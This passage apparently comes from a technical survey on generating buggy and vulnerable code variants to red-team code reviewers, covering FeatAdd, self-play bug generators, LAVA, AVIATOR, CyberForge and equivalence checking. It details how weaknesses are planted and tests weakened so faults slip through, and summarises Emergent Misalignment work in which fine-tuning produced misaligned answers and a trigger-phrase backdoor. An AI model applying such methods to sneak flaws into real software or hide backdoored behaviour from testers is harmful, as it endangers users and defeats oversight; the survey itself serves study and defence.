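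Hamidi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to implement the original descriptions. Of 290 programs, 211 failed a test. The researchers had selected problems on which the model failed at least five times in ten, so this result doesn't show that it usually gets such problems wrong.

### Agents that break code while adding features

Rewriting one function leaves the rest of the project unchanged. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead used a method they call FeatAdd, which gives a coding agent the common programming job of adding a feature to an existing project. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, was told to think of the feature and build it without breaking anything, making related changes in at least two files. If a test then failed, the researchers saved the project as a buggy version. Otherwise the agent kept changing the code until a test failed.

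For comparison, they told the same agent to plant subtle bugs that nobody could find by reading the code alone, a method they call BugInstruct. The results were very different in size:

| | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added, on average | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
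| Bugs that GPT-5 repaired | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Bugs that GPT-4o repaired | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

FeatAdd's bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models to repair, while GPT-4o did worst on BugInstruct's. About half of FeatAdd's added lines were documentation, and about half of the files were new, so the line and file counts overstate how much working code changed. A reviewer of a FeatAdd variant still has to find a fault inside a large, mostly sensible change, as in ordinary code review.

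The kinds of bugs differed too. A language model sorted the bugs into ten categories, and FeatAdd's were spread across them much as human-written changes were. Most of BugInstruct's involved stale shared data or accidental changes to copied objects. The BugInstruct prompt had suggested exactly those kinds of bugs, so a different prompt might have produced a wider mix. Sonwane and colleagues present the narrow range as a weakness of asking for bugs.

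A 32-billion-parameter model went from resolving 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified to 51.9% after further training on repairs of FeatAdd bugs, but stayed at 49.9% when trained on repairs of BugInstruct bugs. A 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse with FeatAdd, falling from 41.1% to 40.4%.

Some of the saved "bugs" are not faults. In one project that generates fake data, the agent added a category, and a test failed because it compared the available categories with a fixed list. In another project, a test failed with a message congratulating the programmer on improving a colour contrast. Scoring reviewers on these variants would overstate their miss rate.

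The method also depends on the agent making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues expect it to become less effective if stronger models stop breaking things when they add features, and suggest using a weaker model to generate the bugs. But a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to notice than those of the model that writes the company's code, which would make them less useful to a red-teamer who wants to know which faults will get through.

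### Training a generator against a fixer

In the methods so far, the generator does not learn from feedback on its bugs. It can do so through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make high-reward attempts more likely. In *self-play*, the generator's reward depends on an opponent that also learns, in this case a *fixer* model that tries to repair the bugs.

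*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model both to generate bugs and to fix them. As generator, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes one change that introduces a bug and another that weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal it. As fixer, it then receives the original tests as a statement of what the code must do. The weakened tests are themselves useful for red-teaming because they recreate the case where a fault has slipped past a project's tests.

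When the prompt just asked for a bug, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Wei and colleagues got harder bugs by telling it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo selected changes from the project's history, while keeping the project runnable. To check that every changed file contributed to the bug, they restored each file separately and rejected the bug if restoring any one of them didn't make at least one failing test pass.

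Real projects are seldom missing large pieces of code, as they are after code removal, and the fixer mostly has to rebuild what was there. So Wei and colleagues also leave the fixer's failed repairs in the code and present the results as new bugs. These *higher-order bugs* combine a requested fault with one the model introduced unintentionally while trying to fix the program. The researchers stop after one such layer, because further layers would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

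The generator's reward depends on *s*, the share of the fixer's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

The reward for a bug is 0.775 if the fixer repairs it in one attempt out of eight, and 0.1 if the fixer repairs it half the time. The generator should therefore learn to produce bugs that the fixer can repair, but only rarely. However, when Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, the resulting model was almost as good at repairing code. They suggest that a single, noisy success rate gives the generator too little information about what made a bug hard.

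### How trained generators drift away from realistic bugs

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game on single Python functions. The fixer receives the task, the buggy code and the output of the failed tests, and makes four attempts to fix each bug.

| Outcome | Generator's reward |
|---|---|
| The bug is invalid: the program does not run, or it passes every test | −1 |
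| No repair succeeds | −0.2 |
| One, two or three repairs succeed | 1 |
| All four repairs succeed | −0.2 |

This reward does not depend on whether a programmer would make the mistake. A payment tool that refused any amount divisible by seven could earn the full reward, although no engineer would write that bug by accident. As training continues, the generator can drift towards bugs that are hard to repair and unlike anything in real code, and the fixer then trains on them.

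To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which has 127 held-out programming tasks, each with four buggy programs from different sources. One is a correct solution in which annotators planted one to four small errors. Another is a model's wrong solution that annotators edited. The other two are unedited wrong attempts at the task by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The tests and instructions are the same for all four, so a difference in results comes from the bugs.

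During ordinary self-play, the fixer improved at first and later got worse on these bugs, especially on the two sources that people had worked on. The final scores show less damage, because the researchers used separate tasks to choose which stage of training to evaluate:

| Share of bugs repaired | Planted by people | Model's error, edited by people | Qwen's errors | gpt-oss's errors | Average |
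|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

*Anchored self-play* is their remedy. It uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from other tasks. Some of these go straight into the fixer's training. The rest of the method rewards the generator for resembling them. A separate model turns each bug's diff into a list of numbers, so that similar edits get similar lists, and the program computes the average similarity to the five closest reference bugs. The generator's reward becomes:

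reward = basic reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

The program caps the last term, so a realistic-looking edit that breaks nothing earns no credit. It also subtracts the recent average, so the generator gains only when its edits resemble the reference bugs more closely than its recent edits did.

The two parts work much better together. Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%, a gain of 7 percentage points. The size of the gain is uncertain because ordinary self-play averaged only 20.9% in another comparison in the same paper.

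Most of the improvement came on the models' own errors. On bugs planted by people, the gain over ordinary self-play was 1.3 points. The planted bugs are not real faults, and they were not especially subtle. They failed 66% of the tests on average, and almost a third failed every test. The models' errors were much harder to repair. Even GPT-5.2, given the test output, repaired only 45% of Qwen's errors and 50% of gpt-oss's, compared with 68% of the planted bugs. One likely reason is that a planted bug sits in an otherwise correct solution, whereas a model that misread the task may have made mistakes throughout its solution.

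The choice of reference bugs affects the result. With only human-planted references, the fixer did best on human-planted bugs (67.5%) but less well overall (34.4%). As few as 50 references helped. A company could therefore use a modest collection of its own past bugs as references for a generator, although the generator would then be unlikely to produce faults unlike those the company has already found.

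### Hard bugs and impossible bugs

Both of these rewards penalise a bug that the fixer never repairs, because it might be impossible to repair, but it might also be a good bug that is slightly too hard for the current fixer. In a trial in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a fixer made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, which left only 13 with mixed results to learn from. A stronger model, the *teacher*, repaired 17 of the 47 at least once.

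SWE-growth compares the fixer's success rate with the teacher's to decide which bugs are useful for training the fixer. The generator earns a reward of 1 for a bug in either of two cases. In the first, the fixer fails every time and the teacher succeeds in at least half its attempts, so the fixer can learn from the teacher's repairs. In the second, the fixer sometimes succeeds but less often than the teacher. The generator loses 1 point for a change that stops the project from running and 0.4 for a change that runs but breaks the editing rules.

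Liang and colleagues started from 101 real issues and a model that scored 27.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues. Training on a teacher model's repair attempts raised the score to 28.5%, and two rounds of SWE-growth then raised it to 31.7%. Self-play that used the teacher's repairs but kept the older generator reward reached 29.9%. The two systems also chose their training tasks differently, so the gap can't be attributed to SWE-growth's new reward alone. That reward doesn't measure realism, so any realism comes from the generator's initial training, which included reversing developers' actual repairs.

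All three systems reward bugs that are hard to repair, usually by a fixer that already knows which behaviour is wrong. A reviewer, by contrast, has to notice a fault without a failing test to reveal it. Deleting half a module may be hard to repair, but any reviewer would notice the missing code. To train a generator for testing reviewers, a red team would need to replace the fixer with a reviewer and reward faults that the reviewer sometimes accepts. It would also need a realism check at least as strong as Choi and colleagues', since the same drift could occur.

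### When training on bad code changes the whole model

Training a generator changes the model itself, which can affect its behavior outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

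A control model trained on secure code showed no such change, so ordinary training on code was not the cause. Another control model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned either, so the insecure code alone was not enough, and the apparent purpose behind it mattered.

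The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often than this one, but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In another experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a routine safety test could easily have missed the problem.

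OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in other fields, such as health, and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. It also identified patterns of activity inside the models that were associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening these patterns increased or reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

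These experiments did not involve bug generators, so the risk to a generator is an inference. Prompting a model to write bugs avoids this hazard because it leaves the weights unchanged. For a trained generator, the security-class control suggests that stating the purpose in every training example could avoid it too. Choi and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that it is a bug generator. Szalontai and colleagues' examples contain only a program and a diff, with no stated purpose, though their bugs are ordinary mistakes rather than concealed security weaknesses.

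Self-play creates a problem when one model learns both to plant bugs and to fix them, because people would later use that same model to repair code. A better score on repair tasks would not reveal whether its behaviour had changed elsewhere. When Choi and colleagues trained the generator and the fixer as separate models, the average repair rate was only slightly lower, at 34.8% compared with 35.5% for a shared model. With separate models, a team can keep the generator in an isolated test environment and never deploy it as an assistant. Before reusing the generator for anything else, the team should test it on questions unrelated to code, both with and without the prompts used in training.

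## How are security weaknesses inserted and confirmed?

A security weakness is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The program keeps working for ordinary users and fails only on input that an attacker has constructed to break it. SWE-smith keeps a variant if at least one test fails on it. A realistic security variant should instead pass all the project's tests, because those tests mostly use the kinds of input that ordinary users send.

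Suppose the payment tool stores amounts in 32 bits, which can hold whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. In many programming languages, a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. The original tool guards against this by refusing any payment above a million before it applies the rule `spent + payment <= limit`. A variant without that check handles ordinary bills exactly as the original does. But if the limit is 100 and the day's spending is 90, an attacker can request a payment of 2,147,483,647. The total becomes negative, which is below the limit, so the variant allows the payment.

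A passing test suite can't confirm an inserted weakness, because a harmless variant would pass too. The tester needs either an input that triggers the failure, or an expert or analysis tool that can show the weakness from the code. Even with a triggering input, the failure can go unnoticed, since a C program that reads past the end of a block of memory often keeps running. Testers therefore compile the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it detects an invalid memory access.

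Researchers label weaknesses with numbers from the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), a community-developed catalogue managed by MITRE. The payment variant is an example of CWE-190, integer overflow. CWE-129 covers failures to check a position in a list. *IntJect*, by Petit, Khanfir and colleagues, gives an example in which the safe program checks that the position is at least zero and less than the list's length. The vulnerable version doesn't check that the position is at least zero, so it accepts −1.

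The CWE catalogue lists types of mistake, and a mistake becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it. A separate list, CVE, numbers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in particular products. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 of CWE in October 2026, with changes to its structure, so a benchmark should record which version its labels come from.

### LAVA and the built-in trigger

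Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA* (2016), wanted to measure how many vulnerabilities bug-finding tools miss. Other researchers had needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real ones. LAVA plants them automatically in C programs:

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes.
2. It looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses. They have little or no effect on which branches the program takes, and the program has hardly altered them.
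3. It picks a later point in the same run where the program calls a function, for example to copy memory.
4. It adds code there that compares the unused bytes with a fixed "magic" value and corrupts the call if they match.

In one example, LAVA changes `memcpy(d, s, n+c)`, which copies data to the address `d`, into `memcpy(d+(b==0x6c617661)*b, s, n+c)`. The variable `b` holds four unused bytes. The comparison gives 0 unless those bytes spell "lava", so the address normally stays the same. If they match, the address moves by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program writes to the wrong part of memory.

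LAVA creates an input that triggers the bug by overwriting chosen bytes in the original file. These bytes hardly affect the program's path, so the program should still reach the altered line. LAVA then runs the program on the new file and keeps the bug only if the program crashes in a way that indicates a memory error. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 10% and 53% worked, depending on the program. The original files never caused a crash.

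The researchers then planted 2,265 bugs in four small programs and gave two tools five hours on each program. One was a *fuzzer*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The other used *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a failure. Together they found 41 bugs.

The bugs were hard for those tools to find but looked artificial. A programmer would have no reason to compare an unused part of a file with a secret number. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) also point to machine-made variable names and data flow that doesn't fit the rest of the code in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. LAVA's helper functions were called `lava_set` and `lava_get`, so anyone reading the code could spot them.

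Fuzzers could also exploit the pattern. The magic value is written in the program, so a fuzzer can collect the program's constants and try each one instead of guessing at random among about 4.3 billion four-byte values. It can also split the comparison into four single-byte comparisons, which takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that relatively simple techniques can find all the bugs in LAVA's best-known collection. Bundt and colleagues found that newer versions of LAVA planted bugs that were harder to find, though still easier than naturally occurring ones.

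A more natural approach is to remove an existing safety check from the program. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues thought this would give realistic results, because a programmer could have forgotten the check. They rejected it because finding the right checks by symbolic execution would take too much computing. *EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2016) instead uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. It looks for places where outside data reaches a sensitive operation, such as copying memory, and removes the checks that make the operation safe. *Chaff Bugs* (2018), which proposes adding bugs to software to deter attackers, notes that the number of such places limits how many bugs this method can produce.

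Bundt and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two approaches. A tool that follows a recorded run can't plant bugs in code that the run never reached, but one that plants them anywhere may not determine whether any input can trigger them.

### AVIATOR: finding the safeguard and removing it

Language models can look for safeguards by reading the code, without an exact analysis of every path. Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *AVIATOR*, interviewed three security researchers, two of them co-authors, about how they would insert a weakness by hand. They built AVIATOR around the answers. Given a safe C or C++ function and a CWE type, it works in four stages:

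1. **Understand the function.** A model describes what the function does, where untrusted data may enter and where sensitive operations happen.
2. **Identify the safeguards.** A model receives a description of the weakness and lists whatever currently prevents it, such as a size check or careful handling of memory.
3. **Transform the code.** AVIATOR retrieves four similar functions from a collection of real vulnerabilities, each in a safe and a vulnerable version. A model uses them as a guide when it changes the function.
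4. **Check the result.** A program rejects changes that affect only comments or spacing. Models and a static-analysis tool then judge whether the requested weakness is present, and failures go back for another attempt.

Lbath and colleagues evaluated the results separately from AVIATOR's own checks:

| Dataset | Functions tested | Evaluation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD100 | 34 short artificial examples, five runs each | formal verifier | 95% |
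| FormAI | 38 more complex artificial examples, five runs each | formal verifier | 91% |
| PrimeVul | 100 functions from real software | reading by three of the authors | 93% (90 of 97) |

The formal verifier, ESBMC, searches mathematically for a way to make the code break a safety rule, within a limit on how many times loops repeat. It can't check the PrimeVul functions because they depend on code outside the dataset. The human reviewers couldn't decide on three of those functions, which the 93% figure excludes. The SARD100 result may be slightly inflated, since the researchers had used that dataset while developing AVIATOR.

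Dividing the work into stages produced most of the improvement. When one model received the function, the weakness type and the retrieved examples in a single prompt, it succeeded on 31% of FormAI attempts. The full workflow with the same model reached 85%, and training the model on 3,789 real pairs raised this to 91%. On the simpler SARD100 functions, the single prompt already reached 84%.

AVIATOR did worst with weakness types that describe a consequence instead of a mistake. It succeeded on one of four functions when asked for a confidentiality weakness, which makes a program reveal information, but on three of the four when asked for the specific mistake that causes the leak.

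### Planting several weaknesses in one file

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can find one weakness in a file can find all of them when there are several. They collected 1,000 files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in each of four languages. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, first listed which of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types could be added to each file without breaking its main functions. This *feasibility mapping* avoids absurd requests, such as a database weakness in a file that uses no database. The model then rewrote each file to include one, three, five or nine of the feasible weaknesses.

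The researchers gave the files to five models and asked for every weakness type present. Llama-3.3-70B, which they considered the most robust of the five, found these shares of the planted weaknesses:

| Language | One planted | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

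In C files with nine weaknesses, the model found about four on average, and it gave the complete list for only 5% of the files. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop after finding a few problems. The Python results don't fit this explanation, because the model found the largest share of weaknesses in files that had nine.

Failed insertions may also have contributed to the drop, since nobody checked that the weaknesses were there. If the generator inserted only six of the nine requested weaknesses, the other three would count as misses. The high scores on C files with one weakness suggest that single insertions usually worked in C, but they don't show whether inserting nine at once did. AVIATOR's 31% success rate with a single prompt is a reason to doubt that it did.

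The five models almost never named a weakness type that hadn't been planted, which is surprising because nobody had checked the GitHub code for existing flaws. Mistral-Small's Python figures are identical to its C figures, probably because of a copying error. The models had to name only the types of weakness, so a correct answer doesn't prove that they found the faulty lines. All five are also much weaker than current models. The benchmark gives a reason to test reviewers on files with several faults, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

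### CyberForge: testing inside the whole project

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, a later project by some of the same researchers, insert weaknesses into complete C and C++ projects and confirm them by running the code. A variant must meet two conditions:

- The altered project passes all its existing tests.
- A *proof of vulnerability*, usually an input file or a short script, triggers the failure in the altered version but not in the original.

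The comparison with the original rules out inputs that would break either version.

The projects come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so it already has working setups for building and running them. CyberForge chooses where to insert a weakness in two ways. The first method selects functions that the project's existing fuzzing programs can reach, has a model weaken a safety check there, and then searches for an input that triggers the weakness, partly by fuzzing. The second looks for code that resembles known vulnerabilities, or has models explore the project for suitable places. After the change, a model traces how outside data could reach the weakness and builds an input that follows that path.

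CyberForge made one variant from Guetzli, Google's image compressor. Each segment of a JPEG file has a two-byte length field. Guetzli checks that this length is between 2 and 65,535 and that the file contains that many bytes. CyberForge deleted the second check. The file that triggers the flaw is 504 bytes long but has a segment with a listed length of 65,535, so the program reads about 65,000 bytes of memory past the end of the file's data. On a web server, that memory could include other users' data. Ordinary images have correct lengths, so Guetzli's tests still pass. The 2014 Heartbleed vulnerability, which exposed the memory of many web servers, was also caused by a missing length check.

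Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts, or 6%, met both conditions. In a test of the second method, 68% of a model's single-pass attempts compiled and passed the project's tests, but none of these variants had a working proof of a weakness. Tracing the data and retrying raised the share with a proof to 7.5%.

Some rejected variants may still be exploitable. The most common reason for rejection was that the proof never triggered the weakness, and a more capable attacker might have found an input that did. The strict check therefore favours weaknesses that are easy to trigger and detect. Four types of memory and pointer error account for 57% of the collection. Only two of the 1,034 variants involve incorrect authorisation, such as letting a user do something reserved for an administrator, so a team worried about permission errors would need a different source.

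The changes are small, although the checks cover the whole project. The median variant adds one line and deletes one, and 1,025 of the 1,034 variants change a single file. The researchers compared the edits with 300 real vulnerability fixes, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the number of functions changed, the distance was 0.165, less than the 0.190 between two sets of real fixes. For the number of files changed, it was 0.123, more than the 0.065 between the real sets. These measures describe how widely an edit is spread across the code and don't show whether a programmer would make the mistake.

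### How strong is each proof?

| Source of variants | Check on the finished variant | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pushkar and colleagues | none | whether the weakness exists |
| AVIATOR, real functions | researchers read the function | whether an attacker could reach the weakness |
| AVIATOR, artificial examples | a formal verifier finds a violation | whether the same change would matter inside a larger program |
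| LAVA | the altered input crashes the program and the original input doesn't | whether the program still works on other inputs |
| CyberForge | all tests pass, and the proof works only on the altered version | how much harm an attacker could do |

A function can contain a weakness that no attacker can reach. If every other part of the payment tool rejects huge amounts before calling the function that adds them up, the sum can never overflow, and a reviewer would be right to accept the function. AVIATOR's checks show that a weakness is present, but Lbath, Amini and colleagues don't claim that it is exploitable.

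Even CyberForge's proof shows only that the failure can happen, not that an attacker could use it to steal data or take control. Its evidence that the program still works for ordinary users is only as good as the project's tests, and half of the projects have 41 tests or fewer.

Stronger proof of a weakness costs more. AVIATOR's electricity cost about $0.44 per thousand variants, while CyberForge cost about $0.25 per confirmed variant. Measuring a reviewer may take only a few hundred variants, so the extra cost is small compared with the damage a wrong label does to the result.

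### Should these generators be public?

A tool that inserts vulnerabilities could help attackers as well as defenders, but most of the projects are public. Davis, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues have published LAVA's code, and the code and data for AVIATOR and CyberForge are also available. The main text of the AVIATOR paper doesn't discuss misuse.

The CyberForge paper gives four reasons for release. Defenders lack training data. The planted weaknesses are changes to copies of open-source code, so publishing them reveals no unknown flaw in software that people use. The proofs carry no harmful payload. Other models already have similar abilities, and the paper mentions Anthropic's Mythos, which reported thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

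These arguments are stronger for the data than for the generator. A generator doesn't give an attacker the access needed to get a change into somebody else's software, but someone who can already submit changes, such as a dishonest contributor, could use it to prepare a harmful one. The training data can also make models more capable. After training on successful repairs of CyberForge's weaknesses, one open model fixed 72.7% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark, up from 58.0%. The researchers acknowledge that such models are better at cybersecurity in general, and knowing how a flaw works can help an attacker too.

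Public collections of bugs become less useful as tests because developers tune their tools to them. The LAVA paper, *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), proposed giving developers new programs with undisclosed bugs and grading their answers automatically. The same concern applies to AI reviewers, which may have seen published variants and their answers in training. A red team can use a public generator and still keep its own variants private, which also keeps working copies of vulnerable software out of circulation.

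## How can a tester know that a variant is really defective?

Asking a model for a fault doesn't guarantee getting one, and only 6% of CyberForge's attempts ended with a proven weakness. In general, a tester has to establish four things about a variant:

1. It compiles.
2. It is not a duplicate of the original or of another variant.
3. It behaves differently from the original on at least one permitted input.
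4. That difference violates the specification, which describes what the system should do.

The first two checks, whether a variant compiles and whether it is a duplicate, are mechanical. In the comparison of Java tools by Wang and colleagues, about 67% of the variants from language models compiled and about 9% were duplicates. Of the variants from rule-based tools, 99.9% compiled and none were duplicates. When variants from GPT models didn't compile, the most common reasons were calls to methods that don't exist (27%) and broken structure, such as unmatched brackets (23%).

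At those rates, 100 variants from a language model leave about 58 for the third check. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the variants at this stage were equivalent to the original, which would be about three of the 58. The share depends heavily on the generator and the code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 4% to 39%.

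### Why no program can always settle the third check

The third check is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program ever stops running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

To see the connection, take any program P and build a variant of the payment tool that works like this:

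1. Run P for as many steps as the daily limit, so a limit of 100 means 100 steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, apply the payment-only rule, `payment <= limit`.
3. Otherwise, apply the correct rule, `spent + payment <= limit`.

If P never stops, the variant always applies the correct rule, so it is equivalent to the original. If P stops after 5,000 steps, the variant is defective because, for example, it allows a further payment of 1 when the limit is 5,000 and 5,000 has already been spent. Anyone who could always tell whether such a variant is equivalent could therefore tell whether P ever stops.

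The argument assumes that limits can be arbitrarily large. If the tool stores spending, payment and limit as 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. A tester could in principle try them all, but a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years.

Many individual variants are still easy to judge. A single input on which the original and the variant behave differently proves that they are not equivalent. Matching results prove equivalence only if they cover every permitted input, so confirming a difference is usually much easier than ruling one out.

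### A difference is not yet a defect

Suppose the original payment tool starts a new day at midnight in London, and a variant starts it at midnight in New York. The two give different answers for several hours every night. If the specification sets a "daily limit" without giving a time zone, a tester can't tell from it which version is wrong.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied AI-written repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. About 30% of them behaved differently from the developers' own repairs on at least one newly generated test. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the disputed behaviour.

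One undecided repair fixed an error that occurred when a program saved a chart to a file. After the chart was reloaded, its link to its drawing surface was empty in the AI's version but available in the developers' version. The only requirement stated in the issue was that the error go away.

These were attempts to fix code, so the proportions may differ for variants that a model made defective on purpose. But a tester who counted every difference as a defect would have lacked support for 55 of the 77 labels.

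A failing test doesn't prove that a variant is defective either, because some tests check incidental details. Wang, Pradel and Liu had to exclude tests of coding conventions, such as one that looks for spaces at the ends of lines. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for judging generated tests, started with 1,144 programming tasks and used a language model to find and remove those with tests that were weak or tied to one implementation. That audit and a separate filter for difficulty left 619 tasks.

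### Running tests on both versions

The simplest way to look for a difference is to run the project's existing tests on the variant. If a test passes on the original and fails on the variant, the two behave differently in that test. If every test passes, the two may still differ in ways the tests don't check.

The payment-only variant passes every test that starts from zero spending, however many there are, because `spent + payment` then equals `payment`. It differs from the original only when

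payment ≤ limit < spent + payment

With a limit of 100 and 90 already spent, a payment of 20 meets this condition, since 20 ≤ 100 < 110.

*Differential testing* finds such inputs by running both versions on many generated inputs and comparing the results. The original's results serve as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down. If spending and payment are random whole numbers from 0 to 100, 5,050 of the 10,201 combinations give different results in the two versions, so ten random tests would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing the fault. Random inputs work badly when the trigger is rare, as with LAVA's bugs, which need one particular four-byte value.

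A language model can write tests that target the changed code. PatchDiff, a tool by Wang, Pradel and Liu, gives a model both versions and examples of how existing tests reach the change. It then prompts the model to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of 133 repairs, while two general-purpose test generators found none. Those generators mostly failed to produce any tests, so the comparison is little evidence of how good their tests are.

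Some apparent differences are false. A test may fail at random, so PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and requires it to pass every time on one of them. A generated test may also use an input that the program was never meant to handle, as happened with two of the four repairs that the researchers judged correct.

### Formal equivalence checking

A *solver* is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions, or proves that none exist. To compare the payment-only variant with the original, a tester would use the solver to find values of `spent`, `payment` and `limit` for which one rule allows the payment and the other refuses it. The solver could return 90, 20 and 100. For the swapped variant, `payment + spent <= limit`, it would prove that no such values exist, so the two versions are equivalent.

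The proof is only as reliable as the solver's model of the program. If whole numbers have no size limit, the rule `payment <= limit - spent` is equivalent to the original. But if the tool uses 32-bit numbers and has no separate check for huge payments, the original's sum can wrap around and approve a huge payment that the rearranged rule correctly rejects. A solver that models 32-bit arithmetic would find this difference, but the defect is in the original.

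Many solvers, like the verifier used on AVIATOR's variants, check only a limited number of a loop's repetitions, so they can miss a fault that appears later.

A tester can sometimes prove more easily that two versions are equivalent by compiling both with the same optimisation settings and comparing the machine code. If the code is identical, so is the behaviour, but the versions may still be equivalent if the code differs. This method did badly in the comparison by Shu and colleagues, partly because they counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer.

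Language models can also write proofs for a solver to check. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five recent models on 200 pairs of short equivalent programs. When asked only whether the programs were equivalent, the models were right in 906 of 1,000 answers. When they were asked for a proof in a fixed format, the checker accepted 56% of their first attempts, and about 80% after they received feedback on their errors. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, got 94% of its proofs accepted without feedback.

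The 906 correct answers don't show that models can tell equivalent programs from different ones. Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 1,000. Some correct answers also came with faulty reasoning. For a program that draws a fractal, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly claimed that two variables had the same values in both versions at the start of each pass through a loop. One version reset them at the end of a pass, and the other at the start of the next. When the models later judged individual steps of their own proofs, they accepted 27 of the 411 steps that the solver had shown to be false.

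### A language model as judge

Many generators ask a language model whether a variant is defective instead of proving that it is. The best-documented example is Meta's equivalence detector, which Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. The detector shows Llama 3.1 70B two versions of a piece of code and asks whether they always do exactly the same thing. If the model answers no, it has to explain how their behaviour could differ.

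The researchers compared the detector's answers with their own reading of 381 variants, 137 of which they judged equivalent. When unclear answers counted as "equivalent", the detector labelled 82 variants equivalent and was right about 65 of them. Its *precision*, the share of variants labelled equivalent that really were, was therefore 65/82, or 0.79. Its *recall*, the share of equivalent variants that it found, was 65/137, or 0.47.

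Two steps raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.96. The first was to compare the text of each variant with the original and label exact copies as equivalent without querying the model. About a quarter of the variants that compiled and passed the existing tests were exact copies. The second was to delete any comments the generator had added and compare the texts again. In 93 of the 381 variants, the generator had added a comment and left the code unchanged. Such comments could easily mislead the detector, which reads comments along with code. One described a bug caused by a missing check for inactive users, although the check was still there.

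Most of Foster and colleagues' variants were either obviously different or obviously the same, and the human judges had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. Foster and colleagues therefore don't credit the high scores to the model's skill at judging equivalence. The higher figures are also approximate, because the paper's count of non-equivalent variants rises from 222 to 260 after the comments are removed, which deleting comments can't explain.

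Their definition of equivalence is also narrower than the one used for red-teaming. They counted a variant as different if it changed any value inside the code under test, even if later code always hid the change from users. A reviewer would be right to accept such a variant, because it doesn't affect the system's behaviour.

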